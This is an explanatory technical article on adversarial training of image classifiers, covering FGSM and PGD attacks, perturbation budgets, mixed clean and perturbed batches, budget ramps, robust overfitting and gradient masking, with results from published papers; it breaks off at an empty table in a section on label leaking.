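# Adversarial training with mixed clean and PGD-perturbed batches and a rising perturbation budget

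## Adversarial examples, the PGD attack and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small input changes chosen to make it fail. Each training step attacks the current model to find slightly altered images with a high loss, then trains the model on those images. A batch can contain only altered images or include some clean ones (a mixed batch), and the limit on the size of the alterations can be at its full value from the first step or rise to it during training (a budget ramp). The effect of either choice depends on how the attack works.

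### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures the error on labelled images, and gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This function is normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Differentiating the loss with respect to the image, with the parameters fixed, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss.

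An adversarial example is a very slightly altered image that a model misclassifies, even though it classifies the original correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, with a perturbation about as big as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

"Very close" needs a number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition formally. Take a classifier with class scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$ and an image $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

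$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition requires $z$ to be a valid image, with all $n$ values between 0 and 1. The distance $d$ is usually the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value: $\|z-x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i|$. The images within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ form the l-infinity ball around it, which is a box centred on $x$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

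An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move by up to 8 levels. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128; a value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. In a colour image the limit applies to the red, green and blue values separately. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attacker may move all of them by the full 8 levels at once. (Papers write this same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the scale they use.)

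### A three-pixel example

A linear classifier shows why so little movement is enough. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the model computes the score $s = w^\top x + b$ and predicts the sign of $s$. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, so the attacker wants $ys$ as low as possible. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $ys$ by $y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term of this sum involves only one pixel, so the attacker can minimise the terms one by one: push pixel $i$ by the full budget against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Each pixel then contributes $-\epsilon|w_i|$, and the worst possible loss within the budget is

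$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(ys \,-\, \epsilon \|w\|_1)}\right), \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i| .$$

Now put in numbers. Let $w = (2, -3, 1)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, with correct label $+1$. The score is $1.0 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3$, which is positive and so correct. The absolute weights add up to 6. At a budget of 8/255 the worst perturbation lowers the score by $6 \times 0.0314 = 0.188$, to 0.112, and the prediction survives. At 16/255 it does not:

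| | Weight | Original value | Worst case at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.437 |
| Pixel 2 | −3 | 0.300 | 0.363 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.137 |
| Score | | 0.300 | −0.076 |

The prediction flips once $\epsilon$ passes $0.3/6 = 0.05$, or 12.75/255. This smallest sufficient perturbation is the image's margin.

With three pixels the attacker needs a fairly large budget, but with thousands the small contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the explanation for adversarial examples in general. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score falls by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels $n$ even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With 3,072 values, weights of magnitude 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 9.6. Random noise that moves each value up or down by the same amount mostly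 cancels out and typically shifts the score by less than 0.2. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with a large budget of 0.25.

### From one gradient step to many

For a neural network there is no such closed formula, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others. The cheapest way round this is to treat the loss as if it were linear near $x$ and apply the linear answer. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

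$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss. FGSM computes one gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget. For logistic regression the result is exactly the worst case. For a deep network it is a guess, and the guess gets worse as the budget grows, since the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at the far corner of the box. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that FGSM fooled a classifier on ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs, about 63% to 69% of the time for budgets anywhere from 2/255 to 32/255. Sixteen times the room bought the attack almost nothing. An attack that took many small steps, towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, succeeded on more than 99% of images.

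Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this many-step kind. It starts at a random point in the box and repeats one update:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

- $u$ is the random start. Each of its entries comes from the interval $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, so repeated attacks on the same image set out from different places.
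- $\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)$ is the gradient at the current point. PGD recomputes it at every step, so the attack can follow the loss as it curves.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, smaller than the budget.
- $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which returns the nearest point of the box. For the l-infinity norm this means clipping: any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original goes back to the limit (and implementations also clip to the valid pixel range).

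For a pixel with an original value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the random start might be 123. If the gradient stays positive, the first two steps raise the value to 125 and then 127. The third would raise it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the sign of the gradient changes.

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, and a deep network's loss has many, so the attack could stop at a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but they noted that isolated, much higher maxima might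 exist where gradient methods do not find them.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If PGD comes close to the worst perturbation, it can supply training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the current parameters. Training then chooses parameters that make this loss low on average over images $x$ and labels $y$, which is the outer minimum. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. In practice, each training step runs PGD on every image in the batch, replaces each image with its perturbed version, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the parameters.

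This last step needs justification because the worst perturbation changes as the parameters change, and the gradient step ignores that. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, states that for a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The justification is therefore partly empirical. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on perturbed training images still fell steadily.

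Their CIFAR-10 network was a residual network (a deep network in which shortcut connections carry features past groups of layers) widened tenfold. Such networks normally contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the current training batch. An image's features during training therefore depend partly on the other images in its batch, and a batch of perturbed images can have different statistics from a clean one.

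The PGD run used 7 steps of size 2 at a budget of 8/255. The accuracies that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports for the wide network, under three kinds of training, are:

| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

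PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to nearly half, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. The network trained on FGSM images (middle row) did better on FGSM-perturbed images than on clean ones, and failed completely against PGD. It had fitted the narrow, predictable pattern that one gradient step produces. At small perturbation budgets, the loss is closer to linear, so the two attacks find similar perturbations and fitting the FGSM pattern does less harm.

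Network size also mattered. At its original width, the same residual network had 92.7% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training but 79.4% after PGD training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, very small networks trained against PGD at a budget of 0.3 gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them within a set budget, and the figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are stated. A stronger attack might succeed on images where the one used failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that the model would classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This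 bound is loose if the attack is weak.

Accuracy under a single attack can be a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network shows. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. It was 86.0% when the attacker had no access to the network and computed the 7-step perturbations on an ordinarily trained one instead. Mądry and colleagues also point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had earlier reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. This cannot be real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

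Robust accuracy depends just as much on the perturbation budget. Under the same set of attacks, JEM-0, one of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, scored 42.55% at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255.

PGD can overestimate a network's robustness even with many steps. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre loss. The cross-entropy loss causes a subtler failure. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

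Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. Whenever progress stalls, they halve the step size and resume from the best image so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which does not change when the scores are rescaled, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

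Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model it fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the PGD figure had been roughly right. It fell much further for some other defences, from 66.9% to 26.93% for one and from 31.4% to zero for another.

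Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use AutoAttack as the standard test for their public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. Because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, they also invite attacks tailored to particular defences. One network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under an attack with more restarts.

In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' model has 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%, but it uses a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, so the gain is weak evidence about the training procedure alone. Robust models across the field still seem to lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared them with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture and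 found a substantial penalty.

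## One training run, step by step

The illustrative run below trains a CIFAR-10 classifier on batches that each mix clean and perturbed images, while the perturbation budget rises from zero during the first half of training. Most of its parts have a source, but the run as a whole does not follow a published recipe.

The run trains on 49,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 100 epochs. The other 1,000 are held out for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters). An epoch is one pass through these 49,000 images, which takes 383 steps with batches of 128.

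```
target = 8/255;  w = 0.5;  K = 10
start from random parameters theta

for each training step:
    t     = epochs completed so far, counting fractions
    eps   = target * min(t/50, 1)
    alpha = eps/4
    lr    = 0.1 before epoch 60, 0.01 before epoch 80, then 0.001

    draw 128 labelled images
    split them at random into C and A, 64 images each

    # attack the current model; theta stays fixed
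    X = A + uniform noise in [-eps, eps]
    repeat K times:
        G = gradient of the loss on X with respect to X
        X = X + alpha * sign(G)
        clip X to within eps of A, then to [0, 1]

    # update the model on all 128 images together
    loss  = (1-w) * (mean loss on C) + w * (mean loss on X)
    theta = theta - lr * (gradient of loss with respect to theta)

    at the end of each epoch:
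        attack the 1,000 held-out images at the TARGET budget
        save theta if their robust accuracy is the highest so far
```

At epoch 10 the budget is 1.6/255 and the step size 0.4/255, so a pixel with an original value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118.4 to 121.6. (The network accepts fractional values, so a budget can be smaller than one level of an 8-bit image.)

### The mixed loss

The quantity that each update lowers is

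$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}} + w\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the mean loss on the clean images in the batch and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the mean loss on the perturbed ones. Setting $w = 0$ gives ordinary training and $w = 1$ gives the min-max objective. With 64 images of each kind and $w = 0.5$, the mixed loss is just the average over the batch.

The adversarial weight $w$ can differ from the share of perturbed images. Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 16 of the 32 images in each batch but counted each perturbed image 0.3 times as much as a clean one. That makes $w = 0.3 \times 16 / (16 + 0.3 \times 16)$, or about 0.23 rather than 0.5.

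How much does mixing weaken the training? There is a rough answer for budgets small enough that the loss is nearly linear within the box. The worst perturbation then raises the loss by $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, by the same argument as for the linear classifier. Averaged over many random splits, the mixed loss on one image is

$$(1-w)\,L + w\left(L + \epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1\right) = L + w\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 .$$

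This is also the loss for a run that perturbs every image with a budget of $w\epsilon$. Under this linear approximation, half-clean batches at 8/255 have the same loss as fully perturbed batches at 4/255. A deep network's loss is not linear across a box of radius 8/255, so the exact figure of 4/255 is unreliable.

 

### Replacing images or adding copies

In each batch of 128, 64 perturbed images replace their originals. The 64 are chosen at random, so over 100 epochs the network trains on each image about 50 times clean and 50 times perturbed. The alternative is to keep all 128 originals and add a perturbed copy of each, which doubles the batch to 256. Kurakin and colleagues chose replacement and noted that it departed from earlier practice. In a paper, "half clean, half adversarial" can refer to either procedure, and the two require different amounts of compute.

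The forward-backward pass, which computes the loss on one image and its gradient, is a convenient unit of compute. Each PGD step takes one pass per attacked image, and the parameter update takes one pass per image in the batch.

| Batch | Attack passes per original image | Update passes | Total | Total over 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 million |
| All perturbed | 10 | 1 | 11 | 53.9 million |
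| Half replaced | 5 | 1 | 6 | 29.4 million |
| Perturbed copy of each added | 10 | 2 | 12 | 58.8 million |

Replacing half the images with perturbed versions saves 45% of the passes that fully perturbed training needs. Adding perturbed copies takes slightly more passes than perturbing everything. Counting passes somewhat overstates the attack's share of the compute, because an attack step does not need parameter gradients, but the order of the three options stays the same. The difference also matters for fair comparison, because the half-replaced run could train for 183 epochs with the passes needed for 100 fully perturbed epochs.

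### Schedules for the budget

Let $t$ be the number of epochs completed and $D$ the length of the ramp, here 50. The linear and cosine schedules are

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}(t) = \epsilon_{\text{target}} \min\left(\tfrac{t}{D}, 1\right), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{cos}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_{\text{target}}\left(1 - \cos\left(\pi \min\left(\tfrac{t}{D}, 1\right)\right)\right).$$

The cosine version starts slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and flattens out as it reaches the target.

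*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of both schedules. Each would reach 16/255 at the end of a 200-epoch run, but the budget is clipped at 8/255, which it reaches at epoch 100. The clipped linear schedule is the same ramp as in the run above, stretched to twice the length. The clipped cosine has a different shape because it is steepest when it reaches 8/255, so it doesn't level off gradually before the cap.

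A two-hinge schedule begins with a period of ordinary training:

$$\epsilon_{\text{hinge}}(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \epsilon_{\text{target}}\,\dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \epsilon_{\text{target}} & t \ge T_2 . \end{cases}$$

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) proposed this schedule in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* for adapting existing models to new tasks. They used $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ in a run of 50 epochs. Scaled to 100 epochs and rounded, $T_1$ and $T_2$ become 25 and 75. The perturbation budgets below are in units of 1/255.

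| Schedule, scaled to 100 epochs | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 75% of target |
| Cosine | 0.76 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 75% |
| Clipped cosine (Liu and colleagues) | 0.39 | 2.34 | 8.0 | 68% |
| Two-hinge (Ngnawé and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 50% |

The two-hinge schedule reduces training compute because the attack can stay off until $T_1$. With half the images replaced, it averages 4.75 passes per image instead of 6. A linear or cosine ramp saves no compute, since ten PGD steps take the same number of passes at any perturbation budget.

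### Why the step size follows the budget

At the full budget, the run's step size is 2/255. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses the same step size as its standard setting for 10-step PGD. Keeping the step size at 2/255 throughout the ramp would weaken the attack in the early epochs, when the budget is still small.

At epoch 10, each value can move within an interval 3.2/255 wide, and a step of 2/255 crosses 62.5% of it. From a random start, five values in eight reach the edge on the first step, and the rest follow on the second unless their gradient changes sign. Before epoch 6.25, the budget is below 1/255 and a single step is wider than the whole interval, so every step moves every value to an edge. The projection still keeps the images within the budget, so the problem doesn't show up in the training log. The run computes ten steps but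 gains little over FGSM. The damage is probably modest, since FGSM does nearly as well as PGD at such small budgets.

A fixed small step is too small by the end of the ramp. Ten steps of 0.4/255 cover only 4/255, so they can't reach the edge of a box of radius 8/255 from the original value.

Setting the step size to a quarter of the budget, as Liu and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, avoids both problems. Ten steps then cover 2.5 times the budget, more than enough to cross the box from one edge to the other. On MNIST they kept the step size at 0.01 and scaled the number of steps instead, using 20 at a budget of 0.1 and 50 at a budget of 0.4. That works too, but the attack needs more compute as the budget rises. Ngnawé and colleagues used the version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

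### The average budget as a confounder

The linear ramp averages half the target budget over the first 50 epochs and the full target over the last 50, so its average over the run is 75% of the target, or 6/255. Training at a fixed 8/255 is therefore stronger on average. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and larger budgets lower it more, so a ramped model might have better clean accuracy just because its training was weaker, even if the gradual increase had no effect.

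One way to check whether the ramp's shape matters is to train a control model at a fixed budget of 6/255 and test both models at 8/255. If they match on clean and robust accuracy, the shape did not matter. This control is imperfect because the ramped model spends its last 50 epochs at the full target budget, and those epochs probably shape the final parameters most. A stricter control would use the same budgets in shuffled order.

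Ngnawé and colleagues ran something close to this second control. They drew a random budget between zero and the target for each epoch, so the average was half the target. Training often failed on the harder datasets. A linear ramp over the whole run has the same average, but it came close to the results of their two-hinge schedule, so the order of the budgets mattered a good deal in their setting. However, they started from pretrained networks, and they attribute the failures to large early perturbations that disrupt adaptation to the new task. A randomly initialized network has no pretrained features to lose, so the result may not carry over to the CIFAR-10 run here.

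Mixed batches are another confounder because, by the linear approximation above, $w = 0.5$ halves the effective budget again, to an average of 3/255. If this run and ordinary PGD training at 8/255 gave different results, the difference could come from the mixed batches, the ramp, or both. Separating their effects takes four runs, with mixed and fully perturbed batches each trained under a ramped and a fixed budget.

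### Where the ramp ends and the learning rate drops

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training usually starts with a large learning rate and cuts it late in the run, often by a factor of ten. In the run above, the ramp ends at epoch 50 and the first cut comes at epoch 60, so the network has ten epochs to adjust to the full budget while updates are still large. If the cut came at epoch 25, when the budget is 4/255, the network would have to adapt to the upper half of the ramp with updates a tenth as large.

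This argument is based on how training works, and the best gap between the end of the ramp and the first learning-rate cut is an open question. Liu and colleagues put both at epoch 100 in their residual-network runs, but they state that they did not fully explore their schedule settings, so their choice is not evidence that the two should coincide.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

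During the ramp, robust accuracy at the current training budget is a misleading measure of progress. The budget rises from 1.6/255 at epoch 10 to 8/255 at epoch 50, so the accuracy can fall even while the network improves. Saving the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would therefore tend to select one from the first few epochs. To avoid this, the pseudocode attacks the held-out images at 8/255 after every epoch, with a step size of 2/255. This adds less than 4% to the run's compute.

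The checks matter most after the learning rate drops. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a fixed 8/255 and tested it throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and also found it on other datasets, including ImageNet, where robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it and gave lower peak robust accuracy. Larger networks were more robust but still lost much of their best robust accuracy by the end.

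The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose a checkpoint for a smaller residual network, and it had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The checkpoint that scored best on the test set itself had 53.3%. Penalties on large weights and two common forms of data augmentation all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave a clear improvement.

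Later work has tied the decline more closely to the learning rate. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut the learning rate at different epochs. Robust overfitting followed immediately each time and did not occur without a cut. They argue that smaller updates let the network memorise the particular perturbations in its training images. To test this, they collected perturbed images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tried them again on later checkpoints. The network got fewer than 25% of them right without a cut but most of them right after one, even though its robustness on test images was falling.

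Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace much of the memorisation to a minority of images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and fall on the test set, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest stayed the same. To reduce the memorisation, they soften the training labels of hard images, so that training pushes the network less strongly to fit them exactly.

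The budget affects how bad the decline gets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 runs at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found more severe robust overfitting at the larger ones. Wang and colleagues went up to 20/255 and found that the problem peaks at around 10/255 and then eases, so a target of 8/255 is close to the worst case. A ramp that finishes before the first cut offers no obvious protection, since the network trains at the full budget during the epochs when overfitting sets in. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by making the attack stronger after the cut.

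Clean accuracy is a poor warning sign for any of this. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified the clean versions correctly, but with smaller margins.

The choice of which checkpoint to test can affect a comparison between ramped and fixed budgets more than the schedule does. Rice and colleagues' network lost 8.2 points between its best and final checkpoints, whereas Liu and colleagues' ramped and fixed-budget CIFAR-10 models differ by less than two points in robust accuracy under PGD. In the runs where Liu and colleagues did not reset the learning rate, they tested the final model at epoch 200. Some of the ramp's advantage in those runs could come from milder overfitting after the learning rate cut. Comparing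 the checkpoints that performed best on held-out data in each run would show how much.

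## Half-perturbed batches on ImageNet with one-step attacks (2016)

The practice of weighting clean and perturbed images equally goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on a mixed loss with $w = 0.5$ and FGSM perturbations. They wrote that other values might do better, but that their initial guess worked well enough that they saw no need to explore further.

Unlike most later researchers, they used the perturbed images largely as a regulariser, to reduce overfitting, so they hoped for fewer errors on clean images too. On MNIST, mixed training lowered the clean error of a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger version, clean error was 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with mixed training. Its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the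 same size left that error at 86% or more. Since clean and adversarial error fell together, they had little reason to tune the weight.

### Moving to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, where the two goals did conflict. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, for about 150,000 steps on 50 machines. Each machine processed batches of 32 images, half of them perturbed, with the relative weight of 0.3 described earlier. They thought it important to include both clean and perturbed images in every batch because the network used batch normalisation.

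Their main attack was a one-step relative of FGSM that does not use the correct label. It finds the class $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least likely and takes one step towards it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\right).$$

Kurakin and colleagues drew a separate perturbation budget for each image because training with a fixed budget made the network robust only at that value. Each budget was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 8/255, truncated at 16/255. The average budget was therefore about 5.8/255, and roughly 72% of the images had a budget below 8/255. Small and large perturbations were mixed from the start of training, whereas a budget ramp covers a similar range in increasing order.

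A network can resist large perturbations and still fail on smaller ones. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) later observed this directly on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. They trained with a one-step attack at a fixed 8/255 and tested 100 points on the line from each image to its FGSM-perturbed version. In a failed run, the network classified both ends of the line correctly but misclassified points in between. These errors appeared in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD collapsed. To prevent this, they checked several points on the line and trained on the misclassified point nearest the original image. Random budgets have a partly similar effect because they spread the training images along the line, but both methods still leave most of the box around each image unsampled.

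### How many perturbed images per batch

Kurakin and colleagues then varied the number of perturbed images in each batch of 32. The table gives the resulting accuracies under the least-likely-class attack. The adversarial weights are computed as $w = 0.3k/(32 - k + 0.3k)$ for $k$ perturbed images, assuming the relative weight stayed at 0.3 in every row.

| Perturbed images of 32 | Adversarial weight | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
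|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Kurakin and colleagues chose 16 perturbed images per batch as a reasonable trade-off. Those images are half the batch, but the clean images carry more than three-quarters of the weight in the loss, so "half clean and half perturbed works best" would be a misleading summary. An even split of the loss would need about 25 perturbed images, close to the row with 24. Anyone who uses 16 perturbed images but weights all images equally gives the perturbed ones more than twice the weight they had in the original training.

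Going from 16 perturbed images to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and did not improve accuracy at 8/255. With 50,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points either way, so the differences among the last three rows at 8/255 mean little. The final row also removes the clean images from both the loss and the batch statistics, and the table can't separate those two effects.

Even networks trained on the recommended mixture lost a little clean accuracy, unlike the MNIST networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. This helps where overfitting is the main problem, as on small datasets, but can hurt on ImageNet, where networks already make many errors on their training images. Extra capacity reduced the loss in accuracy slightly. In a separate comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by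 0.8 points in the standard network and 0.6 in a deeper one.

The top of the table looks suspiciously good. With four perturbed images per batch, which made up about 4% of the loss, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 27.8% to 69.4% without lowering clean accuracy. With 16 perturbed images per batch, accuracy rises from 73.8% at 2/255 to 76.1% at 8/255, which is another warning sign. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the worst perturbation can never rise with the budget. The one-step attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the model.

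### Why the robustness did not last

Attacks with more steps fooled the adversarially trained network. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the least-likely-class step with a step size of 1/255, taking 20 steps at a budget of 16/255. The network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinarily trained network. At a budget of 2/255, the accuracies were 29.1% and 23.3%. Under a many-step version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget they tested.

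They also tried training on many-step perturbations. This took a lot of computation, produced no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, re-examined the same Inception network and explained what had gone wrong. A network can have an equally low training loss on one-step perturbations for two reasons. Either no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or harmful perturbations exist but the gradient at the clean image points away from them. The second case, usually called gradient masking, is apparently easier to reach.

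Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem by moving each image a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total perturbation within 16/256. This raised the network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random start gave only 58.3%, so for this network a random first step worked better than a gradient step. The loss was sharply curved around the images, so the gradient described only a tiny neighbourhood. The loss was not simply flat, since the average gradient was larger than in an ordinary Inception v3.

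Testing the perturbations on other networks provides a second check. Perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, a related network, but those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. This suggests that the trained network's perturbations had become weaker in general, because they should still have worked on Inception v4 if the trained network had only learned to resist strong perturbations. Perturbations computed on Inception v4 fooled the trained network 36.3% of the time, more often than the one-step attack computed on the trained network itself.

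To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. They still replaced half of each batch with perturbed images. For Inception v3, the highest error across a set of attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while clean error rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. The network remained vulnerable to many-step attacks computed directly on it.

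For these reasons, the batch table is limited evidence about PGD training. Its clean accuracies are sound, but the adversarial columns mostly measure how far training had disabled one weak attack, and a small adversarial weight was enough for that. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, which makes it much harder to disable in this way. The loss on perturbed images then stays high, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' networks, and continues to compete with the clean loss. There is no reason to expect robustness to level off at a weight of 23% with PGD. Kurakin and colleagues' failed attempt at many-step training doesn't test this, because they published no comparison of batch mixtures for it.

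### Label leaking

The choice of the least-likely class came from another problem with one-step training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, the network was more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
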